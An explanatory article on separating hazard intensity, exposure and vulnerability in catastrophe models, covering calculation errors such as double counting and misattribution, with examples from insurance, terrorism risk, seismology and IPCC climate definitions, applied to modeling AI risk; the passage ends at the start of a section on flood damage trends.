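# Separating hazard intensity from exposure and vulnerability when modeling AI risk

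## What do hazard intensity, exposure and vulnerability mean in a catastrophe model?

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how much a rare and violent event could cost. Insurers use these models to set prices and reserves for hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and wildfires, and governments use them to plan for disasters. The estimate depends on three inputs. Hazard is the source of harmful events, described by how often they occur and how strong they are. Exposure is the people, property or activities that could be harmed, and their value. Vulnerability is the share of its value that an exposed asset loses in an event of a given strength. Several published frameworks for AI risk now use these three terms from catastrophe modeling.

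Insurers adopted catastrophe models largely because of Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in August 1992. Many insurers were still using a rule of thumb that doubled the largest loss on record, which gave about $8 billion, twice the cost of Hurricane Hugo three years earlier. AIR Worldwide, then a little-known modelling firm, estimated the insured loss at $13 billion within days, according to The Actuary's *Insights* (2025), an article in the magazine of the Society of Actuaries. The final figure was about $16 billion, and nearly a dozen insurers became insolvent. The model underestimated the loss by about a fifth, compared with half for the rule of thumb, which relied on past losses and so couldn't account for storms that had yet to happen or houses built since the last one.

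### From a simulated event to an annual loss

The calculation starts from a catalogue of invented but plausible events. *Catastrophe Risk Models*, a short World Bank guide, puts their number at tens to hundreds of thousands. Modellers build the catalogue from the historical record and physical simulations, so it includes storms that nobody has seen. Each entry has an event frequency, the expected number of such events per year.

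For each event, the model then computes the intensity at each site, which is the event's strength where it meets an exposed asset. The physical quantity used to measure intensity depends on the peril. The Actuary gives the examples of hourly maximum wind speed, flame length for a wildfire, and water depth with current speed for a flood. An earthquake has a single magnitude, which describes the rupture, but thousands of intensities, which describe the shaking under particular buildings. An event's footprint is the set of places it reaches, with the intensity at each.

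Intensity also has to be measurable without reference to the damage done, so a model can use wind speed from an anemometer but not a label such as "devastating", which describes the outcome.

The next input is the exposure data, which describe each property. In models from Verisk, which now owns AIR Worldwide, these data include location, replacement value, occupancy and construction type. Location determines which intensity applies to a property, and replacement value determines how much money is at stake. Construction type and occupancy determine which damage function the model should use.

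A damage function is a curve or table that converts hazard intensity into the share of value lost for one type of asset. The curve is often S-shaped, with almost no damage in light wind, a steep rise as the wind strengthens, and a levelling off near total loss. The World Bank gives the example of 50 percent damage at sustained winds of 150 km/h. Gusts are well above the sustained speed, so a curve fitted to one measure gives wrong results when used with the other. Modellers fit these curves to insurance claims from past events or derive them from engineering models and tests. The World Bank rates the uncertainty at this step as high because there are few events and many factors affect how much damage a building suffers.

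One model can contain tens of thousands of damage functions for different combinations of building characteristics, such as material, use, age and height. Even so, two identical houses in the same wind may suffer different damage. The Actuary describes a roof tile that breaks loose next door and shatters a window, letting the wind in. Models therefore assign a distribution of damage to each intensity, and the damage function gives the average.

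Share lost times value gives a loss in money. Insurance terms such as deductibles and limits then settle how much of it the insurer pays. Summing over the whole catalogue, with each event weighted by its frequency, gives the average annual loss. Before insurance terms, the arithmetic is:

expected annual loss = sum over events of [ event frequency × sum over assets of ( value × share lost at that asset's intensity ) ]

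A common shorthand for this is "Risk = Hazard x Exposure x Vulnerability", which appears in *Impact and risk*, a methods page from GFDRR, the World Bank's disaster-risk facility. The shorthand is useful but a little misleading, because value and frequency are plain multipliers, while intensity affects risk through the damage function, which is rarely linear.

Modellers have not always treated exposure as a separate module. In *Catastrophe Modeling Insights*, a report for the Society of Actuaries' research institute, Rohatgi (2026) describes a classic form with three modules (hazard, vulnerability and financial loss). He says exposure became a fourth when insurers moved from regional estimates to individual, geocoded properties. Satellite imagery and digital property records made that move possible, and regulators began to scrutinise the quality of the data. But The Actuary's article, published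 only seven months earlier, still lists three modules and covers construction and occupancy types under vulnerability.

The number of modules is partly a bookkeeping choice, but a separate exposure module lets an insurer add last year's new houses without changing any damage curves. Disaster researchers separate exposure from vulnerability for a different reason. Some older definitions of vulnerability included exposure, as PreventionWeb's *Vulnerability* recounts, but specialists now distinguish the two because a person can be exposed to a hazard without being susceptible to it. Similarly, a concrete bunker on a hurricane coast is exposed to storms but unlikely to be damaged by them.

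### A windstorm, one input at a time

Suppose a gust of 50 m/s (180 km/h) hits 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each, so the exposure is $300 million. The damage function for this type of house gives a loss of 8% of value at 50 m/s, so the storm costs $24 million. If the chance of such a storm is 2% a year, the expected annual loss is $480,000. The figures are invented, and each row of the table below changes one of them.

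| Change | Share of value lost | Loss if the storm comes | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | $24 million | $480,000 |
| Yearly chance rises from 2% to 4% | 8% | $24 million | $960,000 |
| 2,000 houses instead of 1,000 | 8% | $48 million | $960,000 |
| Stronger roofs halve the damage at 50 m/s | 4% | $12 million | $240,000 |
| Gust of 60 m/s, where the same curve gives 20% | 20% | $60 million | $1,200,000 |

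Doubling the storm's frequency has the same effect on the expected annual loss as doubling the number of houses it hits. But an insurer with $30 million in reserve can pay for each of the more frequent storms and not for a single storm that hits twice as many houses.

The share of value lost changes in both of the last two rows. Stronger roofs lower the damage curve, which is a change in vulnerability. A stronger gust moves the houses further along the same curve, which is a change in hazard. Someone who saw only that the share had risen from 8% to 20% would need a separate measurement of the wind to tell whether it had strengthened or the houses had decayed. The last row also shows the limits of the multiplication shorthand, because a fifth more wind causes two and a half times the loss.

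Insurance terms such as deductibles make the insurer's loss depend on how evenly the damage is spread. Suppose each of 1,000 houses has a $10,000 deductible. If every house loses exactly the average, $24,000, the insurer pays $14,000 on each, or $14 million in all. If half the houses are undamaged and the other half lose $48,000 each, the average is the same, but the insurer pays $38,000 on each of 500 houses, or $19 million. This is one reason to model the spread of damage as well as its mean.

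A real catalogue also holds more than one storm. If the 60 m/s gust is a second event with a yearly chance of 0.5%, it adds $300,000 to the expected yearly loss, for a total of $780,000. This total is also the area under an exceedance curve, which plots the yearly chance of losing at least a given amount. Here that chance is about 2.5% for losses up to $24 million, then 0.5% up to $60 million. GFDRR computes its expected annual impact as this area. Because it works from a limited set of return periods, it totals the rectangles drawn below the curve and those drawn above it, then takes the mean of the two totals. The same page also describes the sum as each impact multiplied by its exceedance probability. The area is the safer reading, because multiplying literally would give $900,000 in this example, since the 2.5% already includes the chance of the larger storm.

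### When the separation is legitimate

Changing one input while the others stay fixed makes sense only if the same damage function applies whichever event brings the wind. The condition is that, given the intensity and the type of asset, damage does not depend on which event produced that intensity. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(damage | intensity, asset, event) = P(damage | intensity, asset)

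Statisticians call this conditional independence. It requires that a storm affect a house only through the intensity at that house. This is compatible with the fact that bigger storms do more damage.

Some software builds the condition into its file formats. Oasis LMF is an open-source modelling platform funded by the insurance industry, and its *Oasis Model Data Formats* sets out two central tables. The footprint file gives a probability distribution of intensity for each pairing of event and area. The vulnerability file gives a probability distribution of damage for each pairing of intensity and asset type. It has no column for the event, so a modeller who believed that hurricanes and winter storms did different damage at equal wind speed would have to represent that difference elsewhere. According to the Oasis LMF documentation, one of the platform's simulation tools draws an intensity,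 then independently draws damage from the function for that intensity.

The condition applies to each asset separately, so neighbouring houses can still be badly damaged together. The platform models this by giving items a group number, and items with the same number share the random draw for damage, according to Oasis LMF's *Oasis File Formats*.

Whether the condition holds depends on the measure of intensity. Two storms could both have peak gusts of 50 m/s, with one lasting twenty minutes and the other ten hours. If hours of strong wind loosen roof fixings, knowing which storm it was would improve a damage estimate based on peak gust alone. The usual remedy is to add a second variable to the measure. Flood models pair depth with current speed, and a wind model could pair peak gust with duration.

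Earthquake engineers call a measure that passes this test "sufficient." *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions* (Luco and Cornell, 2007), an early source for the term, compared candidate measures on three buildings. The traditional version of the test has two stages. Engineers simulate a building under many recorded earthquakes and regress its response on the intensity measure. Then they regress the unexplained part of the response on the earthquake's magnitude and, separately, on its distance. If neither has a statistically significant effect, usually at the 5% level, they treat the measure as sufficient.

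Dahal, Burton and Handcock (2023), in *Comparative assessment of alternative methods for evaluating the optimality of ground motion*, applied this test and several newer ones to ten intensity measures and ten wood-frame building designs. Peak ground acceleration and the spectral acceleration at the building's own natural period did best. Passing the traditional test is limited evidence of sufficiency, because a small set of earthquake records may fail to reveal a dependence that exists. Partly for that reason, it is useful that Dahal and colleagues also score the degree of sufficiency, by measuring how much the predicted response changes when magnitude and distance are added to the model.

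The condition is a simplifying assumption. An analyst can drop it and let damage depend directly on magnitude and distance, but this quickly adds work because the earthquake records must match the mix of magnitudes and distances that produce each level of shaking at the site. Most analysts prefer to look for a better intensity measure.

Separating the components lets analysts trace a change in the loss estimate to the component responsible. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (FCHLPM) reviews hurricane models for insurance use. Its 2025 standards require a firm that revises its model to report the percentage change in statewide losses from all revisions combined and from each component's revision alone, using the same exposure data. Without that breakdown, lower modeled wind speeds and a harsher damage curve could offset each other, and neither change would show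 in the total.

### Other meanings of the same words

"Exposure" is the easiest of the three terms to misread. The United Nations definition, in UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), covers people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets "located in hazard-prone areas". In toxicology, the word means contact with a substance, or the dose received. Rohatgi uses both senses in a single document, defining the exposure module as what is at risk and where, and soon afterwards citing research that links wildfire smoke exposure to a 42% increase in sudden cardiac arrests. In a catastrophe model, the concentration of smoke at a person's address would be intensity, and the person would be the exposure.

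Labour economists use "exposure" in another sense, to mean how much an occupation's tasks overlap with the tasks AI can perform or assist with. An occupation with a high score may see higher wages or lost jobs, so the score cannot be used as a measure of value at risk.

"Vulnerability" has a similar problem. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines it as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or assets more susceptible to a hazard. That is broader than a damage function, though both describe susceptibility to a hazard. Vulnerability also differs from the size of the loss. PreventionWeb points out that well-off people often lose more in a disaster because they own more. In the terms used here, their exposure is larger, but the share they lose may be small.

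In computer security, a vulnerability is usually a specific flaw, such as a bug that lets an attacker in. FAIR Institute's *What Is Vulnerability?* criticizes security writers, with some justification, for also using the word to mean the general state of being open to attack and leaving readers to work out which sense applies. A count of flaws can't replace a damage function, because a server with one flaw may lose everything while a server with forty loses nothing if no attacker can reach it.

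The arithmetic of a catastrophe model isn't specific to natural disasters, and the UN's definition of a hazard, as given in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, already includes human activity. AI is difficult to model this way because one system can fill several roles at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides its guidance into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI, and draws the three as overlapping circles. A bank might, for example, use one AI model both to write its payment software and to review that software for errors. A defect in the model can put faults into the code, which makes the model a source of harm. The model is also an asset that an attacker could corrupt. And it is part of the bank's defence,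 so the defect that produced a fault may also stop the review from catching it. A fault of the same size from a human programmer might do far less damage, because the reviewer would not share the programmer's blind spot. The damage at a given intensity therefore depends on which event occurred, and an analyst who uses the ordinary damage function will misjudge the loss or, in trying to correct for it, count the same defect twice.

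## What errors arise when the components are mixed?

The bank's defective model could lead an analyst to double count, letting one causal path raise the loss estimate through two components. An analyst can just as easily multiply the averages of components that rise and fall together, or misattribute a change in loss to a component that did not cause it. All three errors can occur even when each input is accurate.

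### Counting reach twice

Suppose 100 firms use the same AI model for the same task, with $1 million at stake in each. A
 defect that reaches every firm and destroys 5% of the value costs $5 million in total. If 400 firms use the model a year later, the defect costs $20 million, even though it is no worse at any one firm and each firm is as well protected as before.

An analyst might include reach in the intensity scale, reasoning that a defect in a widely used model is a bigger event. Quadrupling the reach then quadruples the intensity score. If the share lost is proportional to intensity, it rises from 5% to 20%, and the estimate becomes 400 × $1 million × 20%, or $80 million, which is sixteen times the original loss and four times the true loss.

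In symbols, with N firms, value v at each, and a share d(I) lost at intensity I, the loss from one event is

L = N × v × d(I)

L grows in proportion to N if I describes only the strength of the defect at each firm, but with N² if the analyst makes I proportional to N. With a curved damage function, where a 1% rise in intensity raises the share lost by b%, the exponent becomes 1 + b. If b = 2, the fourfold expansion would raise the estimated loss 64-fold.

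This mistake is hard to notice at first because a model calibrated on the original 100 firms gives the right answer for that number. The estimate is wrong only when deployment rises above or falls below 100 firms. With 25 firms, the estimate is a sixteenth of the original loss, but the true loss is a quarter of it.

An insurer that priced on the faulty estimate would charge the 400 firms four times too much. The error would also lead a company to prefer a cap on deployment over backups that work equally well. Halving deployment to 200 firms would save half the loss, but the faulty model puts the saving at three-quarters. Backups that halve the share lost save half in either model.

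A sensible rule, proposed here, is that a variable may enter two components only through two distinct causal paths. The analyst names the mechanism behind each entry, then checks whether the variable would still change the loss through one if the other were blocked. Housing density passes this test in a wildfire model because closely packed houses put more property in the fire's path and also heat their neighbours as they burn, which raises the intensity next door. Wide deployment of an AI model can also pass, for instance if popularity attracts more attackers as well as adding users.

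Loose definitions make it easy to count a component twice. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes vulnerability as including exposure, along with the capacity to cope and adapt. Multiplying a vulnerability index built that way by an exposure figure would count exposure twice. The same kind of error can arise in AI safety. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define hazard as severity and prevalence together, then suggest weighting risks by the probability of each hazard. If prevalence means how often the hazard occurs, this counts frequency twice. They avoid the problem by calling their equation notional and saying that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction, but a reader who puts numbers into it could still make the error.

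### Multiplying averages

Double counting adds something to the estimate that should not be there. An analyst can also leave out any correlation between the components by averaging each one separately and multiplying the averages.

Let H be the intensity at a site and V the loss per unit of intensity there, and let E[ ] stand for an average over sites. Each quantity can be written as its average plus a deviation. When the two are multiplied out, the terms containing a single deviation average to zero, which leaves

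E[HV] = E[H] × E[V] + Cov(H,V)

The last term, the covariance, is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when H and V tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The table gives two cases, each with two equally common kinds of site.

| Values of (H, V) | Product of averages | Covariance | True average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (3, 3) | 4 | +1 | 5 |
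| (1, 3) or (3, 1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The first case could be a coast where the weakest houses stand in the windiest places, and the second a coast where strict building codes apply only in the windiest places. An insurer using averages would charge 4 on both coasts, which is a fifth too little on the first and a third too much on the second.

The averages also do not show where protection would reduce losses most. On the first coast, lowering V by one unit at the windy sites reduces the true average loss by 1.5, while the same change at the calm sites reduces it by 0.5. The product of averages falls by 1 in either case.

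Including exposure gives three covariances, plus a term for all three components varying together, since the most valuable houses may also stand on the windy shore. A catastrophe model accounts for all of these by multiplying the components at each site for each event before adding up the results. The components can therefore be correlated across sites and still be modeled separately, provided the conditional independence described earlier holds.

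### The dispute over threat × vulnerability × consequence

In American homeland security, ignoring the dependence between risk components became a subject of public debate. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. These terms differ from those in a catastrophe model. Threat is usually the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds. Consequence is the loss from a successful attack, so it combines exposure with the share of it that is lost.

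Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula could not guide spending on defence. It does not adjust for correlations among its components. Risks estimated with it are not additive, and the scores do not show how to divide a budget. The numbers are also subjective and ambiguous. He proposed instead a two-level optimisation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind.

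The correlations can even reverse a ranking, as Brown and Cox (2011) stressed in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to a defender of the formula. For example, the first coast in the table has a true average loss of 5, but the product of its averages is 4. A place where H and V are always 2.1 has an average loss of 4.41, so the product of averages wrongly ranks the coast below it.

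Attackers who gather information create another difficulty. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), also by Brown and Cox, gives a hypothetical attacker two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the death toll of either to 200,000. The attacker should choose B on those odds, so heavy protection against B looks best.

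But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work. He then uses B in the 60% of cases where it will work and A in the rest. Heavy protection against B now saves an expected 540,000 lives, while light protection against both saves 576,000. An analyst who assigned each target a fixed threat before considering what the attacker could learn would choose the worse defence.

The National Research Council's committee reached a similar conclusion after examining six of the department's models and methods at the request of Congress. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise the problem, but for terrorism it called their product "not an adequate calculation tool", because the components depend on one another and feedbacks exist. But it rated the department's earthquake, flood and hurricane models, which use the same formula, as near the state of the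 art.

According to the committee, an analyst could in principle capture the dependence by estimating conditional distributions, and still multiply them. Feedback is harder to represent because a fixed set of numbers can't show how a change in vulnerability changes the threat, as when guards at one target lead attackers to choose another.

The committee also found that FEMA had set vulnerability to 1.0 in its formula for allocating grants, partly because its staff could not assess every applicant in the time allowed. Vulnerability therefore had no effect on the scores. Threat had a weight of only 10 or 20%, so the formula came close to ranking places by population. Two cities of the same size could score alike even if one was far better protected.

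Multiplying the components is defensible if the probabilities are conditional and the result is treated as a rough estimate. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) write risk as P(A) × P(S|A) × C, the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times the consequences of success. They call this expected loss a "useful first-order indicator" and make every probability conditional on a stated baseline of defences and intelligence, so analysts must reassess the probabilities when defences change. They also note that stating probabilities as numbers can prevent misunderstanding. A 1951 intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but its writers had meant odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20.

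That defence works for estimating the rough size of a risk under a fixed set of safeguards. It is much weaker for choosing between safeguards, since each option needs its own estimate of how people will respond. For the same reason, the product of the components should be safer to use for accidental defects in AI systems than for deliberate misuse, where people can change their methods in response to safeguards.

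The product of the components can be a poor guide to spending even when they are independent. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated choices under conditions favourable to simple formulas, with independent components and measures that did not interact. Ranking by the size of the risk achieved as little as 60% of the best possible reduction for a given cost, while ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% at all but the smallest budgets. A large risk may be expensive to reduce, and a formula for its size does not include that expense.

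### Crediting the wrong component

Misattribution is an error in explaining a loss, and it can occur even when the total is exactly right. Suppose exposure rises from $100 million to $200 million while the share lost in an event rises from 10% to 15%. The loss goes from $10 million to $30 million. An analyst would misattribute the increase by crediting too much or too little of the extra $20 million to exposure.

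Changing exposure first adds $100 million at the old 10%, which is $10 million, and leaves $10 million for the damage share. Changing the damage share first adds 5% of the old $100 million, or $5 million, and leaves $15 million for exposure. The algebra shows why the answers differ. With X for exposure, V for the damage share, Δ for a change, and the subscript 0 for a starting value:

ΔL = ΔX × V₀ + X₀ × ΔV + ΔX × ΔV = 10 + 5 + 5

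The final $5 million, the interaction, exists only because both components changed. The order of calculation gives it to whichever changes last.

Banks do the same arithmetic when they calculate expected credit loss as the amount owed at default, times the probability of default, times the share lost. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, illustrate the problem with a sales forecast of $32 against actual sales of $10. Correcting price first assigns $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume, while correcting volume first assigns $10 to price and $12 to volume. The order therefore determines which component appears to contribute more to the gap.

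One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a component's contribution over every possible order. This gives (10 + 15) / 2 = $12.5 million for exposure and (10 + 5) / 2 = $7.5 million for the damage share, so each component receives half the interaction. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this method satisfies together: the contributions sum to the total, the order of the inputs makes no difference, an input with no effect gets nothing, and the contributions are linear in the outcome being explained.

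The logarithmic method starts from proportional growth. Exposure doubled and the damage share grew by half, and 2 × 1.5 = 3, the growth in loss. Logarithms turn that product into a sum:

ln 3 = ln 2 + ln 1.5, or 1.099 = 0.693 + 0.405

Exposure accounts for 0.693 / 1.099, or 63%, of the $20 million, which is about $12.6 million. The damage share accounts for the other 37%, or about $7.4 million. Energy researchers use this method widely, and *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) is a practical guide to it. The method needs an adjustment when a component starts at zero, as exposure does before a product launches, because zero has no logarithm.

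| Question | Exposure | Damage share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did each add, if exposure changed first? | $10m | $10m | $20m |
| What did each add, if the damage share changed first? | $15m | $5m | $20m |
| What did each add on average over both orders? (Shapley) | $12.5m | $7.5m | $20m |
| How much of the proportional growth came from each? (logarithmic) | $12.6m | $7.4m | $20m |
| How much would reversing this change alone save now? | $15m | $10m | $25m |

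The Shapley and logarithmic answers are close here, but the Shapley figures assume that both components rose together in equal steps, while the logarithmic figures assume steady percentage growth. Mei and Lin's *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that a different path between the same endpoints may produce a different split. There is no single correct way to divide the interaction that an analyst could find in the data. Muller (2006) goes further, arguing that analysts have no basis for demanding a method that leaves nothing unassigned. It is therefore reasonable to report the $5 million interaction on its own line.

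Mitigation decisions should use the last row of the table. Restoring the damage share to 10% would save $10 million in the next event. If such an event were certain and the work cost $9 million, it would be worth doing, but a manager who took the Shapley figure of $7.5 million as the benefit would reject it. The savings in the last row sum to more than the original increase because reversing either change removes the whole interaction, so a manager who reversed both and claimed $25 million in savings would count the interaction twice.

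An insurer can set the wrong price even when the total loss is correct. If it attributes the increase to exposure, it may expect the loss per dollar insured to stay the same and keep charging new customers for a 10% damage share when the true share is 15%.

Averaging over orders also requires every combination of old and new values to make sense. Three components have eight combinations, so an analyst who has the all-old and all-new results needs six more runs. *AutoCF* (2026), a flood-modelling study, ran all eight combinations of three flood drivers and applied the Shapley method separately to water depth and to the buildings and people affected. Some combinations are harder to run. Mei and Lin give the example of a forecasting model that works only with a particular data format, and advise treating such dependent inputs as a single input.

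No averaging method can correct a mislabeled component. In the windstorm example, the arithmetic would be the same whether the rise from 10% to 15% came from hazard or from vulnerability. The National Research Council found a related problem in a security index for a group of facilities in Chicago. On hypothetical data, improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, and the department's analysts reported a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell whether that meant 31% less expected loss, 31% fewer casualties or something else. It added that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, their order could be reversed.

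## How did earthquake, climate and vehicle safety analysts separate them?

Seismologists faced the problem of mislabeled components early, because damage is the main record of how hard the ground shook in most historical earthquakes. Climate researchers and car engineers had a similar problem because of how they defined their terms. All three fields found workable fixes, but each fix requires information that the older method didn't need.

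### Reading shaking from damage

An earthquake intensity scale gives each town a number based on what happened there, such as whether sleepers woke, crockery fell or walls cracked. This requires no instruments. But shaking that destroys a mud-brick hut may do little to a modern office block, so an investigator who goes by damage alone will conclude that a town of weak houses shook harder than a town of strong ones. The hazard record then includes vulnerability, and anyone who later applies a damage function for weak houses to it counts their weakness twice.

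According to *European Macroseismic Scale 1998* (Grünthal, 1998), the early earthquake intensity scales that ignored building type were mostly for small regions where one could assume average houses. Richter's 1956 version of the Modified Mercalli scale and the 1964 MSK scale both sorted buildings by construction type, but this was still too crude because strength often varies as much within a type as between types.

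The European scale (EMS-98) has twelve degrees of intensity and sorts buildings into six vulnerability classes, from A (weakest) to F. A building's starting class depends on its construction type. Workmanship, state of repair, regularity of shape and earthquake-resistant design can then move it up or down. For example, a brick building with concrete floors is normally class C, but a weak ground floor puts it in class B.

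The investigator next grades the damage from 1 (hairline cracks) to 5 (near or total collapse) and judges whether few, many or most buildings in a class reached each grade. *European Macroseismic Scale 1998 (EMS-98)*, a guide from Catalonia's mapping institute (ICGC), defines these terms as roughly 1–15%, 15–55% and 55–100% of the buildings.

Suppose 30% of the houses in a town have large cracks in most of their walls (grade 3 damage). The intensity is VII if the houses are class A, VIII for class B, IX for class C and X for class D. An investigator who mistook class A houses for class C would overstate the intensity by two degrees.

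To make this correction, the investigator must know the building stock before inferring anything about the shaking, including the number of undamaged houses, which old accounts seldom give. If the houses in a historical report could be class A or B, Grünthal suggests working out the intensity for each and reporting the range. Adding a new building type requires a panel of experts, and a USGS report on using the scale in the United States and New Zealand has a section on common structures that the scale lacks. Where every house is class A and most have collapsed, investigators cannot tell intensity X from XI or XII.

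EMS-98 is still partly circular. Effects on people and household objects depend much less on building strength than building damage does, but the scale describes degrees X to XII almost entirely by building damage. The guidelines also allow an investigator to resolve an anomaly by choosing a less likely vulnerability class, so the damage can influence the class that is supposed to correct for it. Because the scale partly defines intensity VIII as the level at which many class B buildings suffer grade 3 damage, a damage function fitted to these intensities will partly reproduce that definition.

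An accelerometer records ground motion directly, which avoids the circularity of inferring intensity from building damage and then using it to predict damage. But the instrument has to be near the site during the earthquake, and there are few instrumental records from before 1900. Analysts also can't easily convert the old intensities into accelerations. Grünthal reports that the scatter between intensity and peak ground acceleration is so large that predictions of one from the other mean little, although using spectral acceleration may reduce it. It therefore makes sense to fit damage functions to instrumental records where they exist, and to use EMS-98 mainly for earthquakes that no instrument recorded.

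### Counting uncertainty about soil twice

Soft soil can amplify shaking, so a house on a river plain may suffer more than an identical house on rock nearby. EMS-98 treats this amplification as part of the intensity, and Grünthal tells investigators never to lower a reading because of the soil. This works for describing a past earthquake, but analysts predicting future shaking at a particular site often separate out the soil's effect. They first calculate the shaking for a reference rock condition, a standard type of firm ground, and then apply an amplification factor for the local soil. The conventions proposed later for AI use the same idea of a fixed reference setting.

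The difficulty is that uncertainty about the soil can enter at both steps. Equations for predicting ground motion usually come from recordings at many sites. *Non-Ergodic Site Response in Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Stewart, Afshari and Goulet, 2017) describes the usual "ergodic" assumption that average effects from global databases apply at the site of interest. The scatter in those databases therefore includes differences in soil between sites.

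*Evaluation of Probabilistic Site Specific Seismic Hazard Methods* divides the scatter into three parts: differences between earthquakes (τ), consistent differences between sites (φ_S2S), and the variation that remains at a single site (φ_SS). If the parts are independent, their squares add up:

σ² = τ² + φ_S2S² + φ_SS²

Now suppose an analyst pays for a study of the local soil, which gives a specific amplification factor with its own uncertainty, δ. Adding δ² to the full σ² counts uncertainty about the soil twice, because φ_S2S already allows for not knowing what the soil does. The repair is to remove φ_S2S first:

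σ_site² = τ² + φ_SS² + δ²

Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues took this approach for a new nuclear site in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization* (2014). They distinguish random differences between earthquakes (aleatory variability) from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Analysts usually represent epistemic uncertainty with several weighted models, so adding δ² to the rest is a simplification, but it shows the size of the error.

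The table below uses invented values of 0.4 for each of τ, φ_S2S and φ_SS and 0.2 for δ, on a natural logarithmic scale. The last two columns give the chance that shaking at the site in a given earthquake exceeds four or eight times the median prediction.

| Uncertainty about the soil | Combined standard deviation | Over 4 times the median | Over 8 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.57 | 0.7% | 0.012% |
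| Counted once | 0.60 | 1.0% | 0.026% |
| Counted twice | 0.72 | 2.7% | 0.20% |

Double counting makes the most extreme shaking look more than seven times as likely as it is. This matters most for nuclear plants, whose designers plan for very rare events. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues point out that even small reductions in sigma can markedly change hazard estimates for such rare events.

The first row shows the opposite mistake. Ulmer, Rodriguez-Marek and Green warn in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in Site Effects in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that adjusting an analysis for rock with fixed soil factors leaves out the uncertainty in those factors. An analyst who wants the smaller sigma therefore has to study the site and account for the uncertainty in that study. Leaving out that uncertainty makes the estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error for a nuclear plant.

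### The IPCC's changing definitions

Climate researchers' terms overlapped in a similar way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) defined vulnerability by the kind, size and speed of the climate change a system faced, its sensitivity and its capacity to adapt. Vulnerability therefore included both hazard and exposure. The IPCC synthesis report of the same year described exposure as the rate and magnitude of climate change, which a catastrophe modeller would call hazard.

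On that definition, a town becomes more vulnerable when rainfall increases, even if its people and buildings have not changed. An assessor who multiplied this vulnerability by a flood hazard would count the rainfall twice.

The IPCC's 2012 special report on extreme events treated hazard, exposure and vulnerability as separate determinants of risk, largely for practical reasons. *Determinants of risk*, a chapter of that report by Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012), describes trends in exposure and vulnerability as major drivers of changes in disaster risk. The chapter's abstract, in IPCC (2012), adds that effective adaptation depends on assessing those changes properly. A planner with a single combined score can't tell whether a town needs stronger houses or fewer houses on the flood plain.

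The change meant that vulnerability scores calculated under the 2007 definition were not comparable with later ones, and many researchers went on using the older concept. One reviewer of a draft complained that the chapter's title caused confusion by highlighting exposure and vulnerability separately, contrary to the panel's standard definition (record of review comments, IPCC 2011).

The 2014 assessment kept the three components separate, but Viner (2020) notes that its glossary described risk as the result of their interaction without clearly saying that risk changes over time. The sixth assessment corrected this. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), its guidance for authors, says that hazard, exposure and vulnerability can each change because of the climate, economic development or deliberate action. Under this guidance, authors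 who assume that one component stays constant should say so, because the assumption can affect even the direction of the change in risk.

The same guidance added risks from responses to climate change, whereas earlier headline messages had concentrated on the impacts of climate change itself. A policy may fail to achieve its aim or do harm elsewhere. For example, a biofuel programme may raise food prices and leave people hungry without any flood or drought. Reisinger and colleagues accept that the three-part scheme does not generally apply to such cases.

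Other responses affect risk by modifying hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as an IPCC diagram for the sixth assessment shows. A sea wall, for example, reduces flooding but may attract new houses, and the people living behind it may stop preparing for floods. An assessor who re-estimated all three components and then gave the wall a separate score would count its effects twice.

Reisinger and colleagues also tell authors not to write "flood risk" when they mean only the frequency and intensity of floods. They single out studies that report a "fraction of attributable risk" but measure only changes in the probability or magnitude of a weather event. Even "hazard" can be a loaded word, since it implies that the event does harm. The panel's physical scientists therefore introduced the neutral term "climatic impact driver" for changes that may be harmful, harmless or beneficial. These distinctions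 are useful, but they give authors more terms to translate when summarising studies that use the older vocabulary.

### Splitting a rising flood loss

Reported damage from river floods rose by about 5% a year from 1980 to 2010, according to ISIpedia's *Is the observed positive trend in global flood damages*. That trend alone does not show that climate change was making floods worse. *Climate signals in river flood damages emerge under sound regional disaggregation* (Sauer, Reese and colleagues, 2021), the study that ISIpedia summarizes, split the trend into the effects of climate, exposure and vulnerability.

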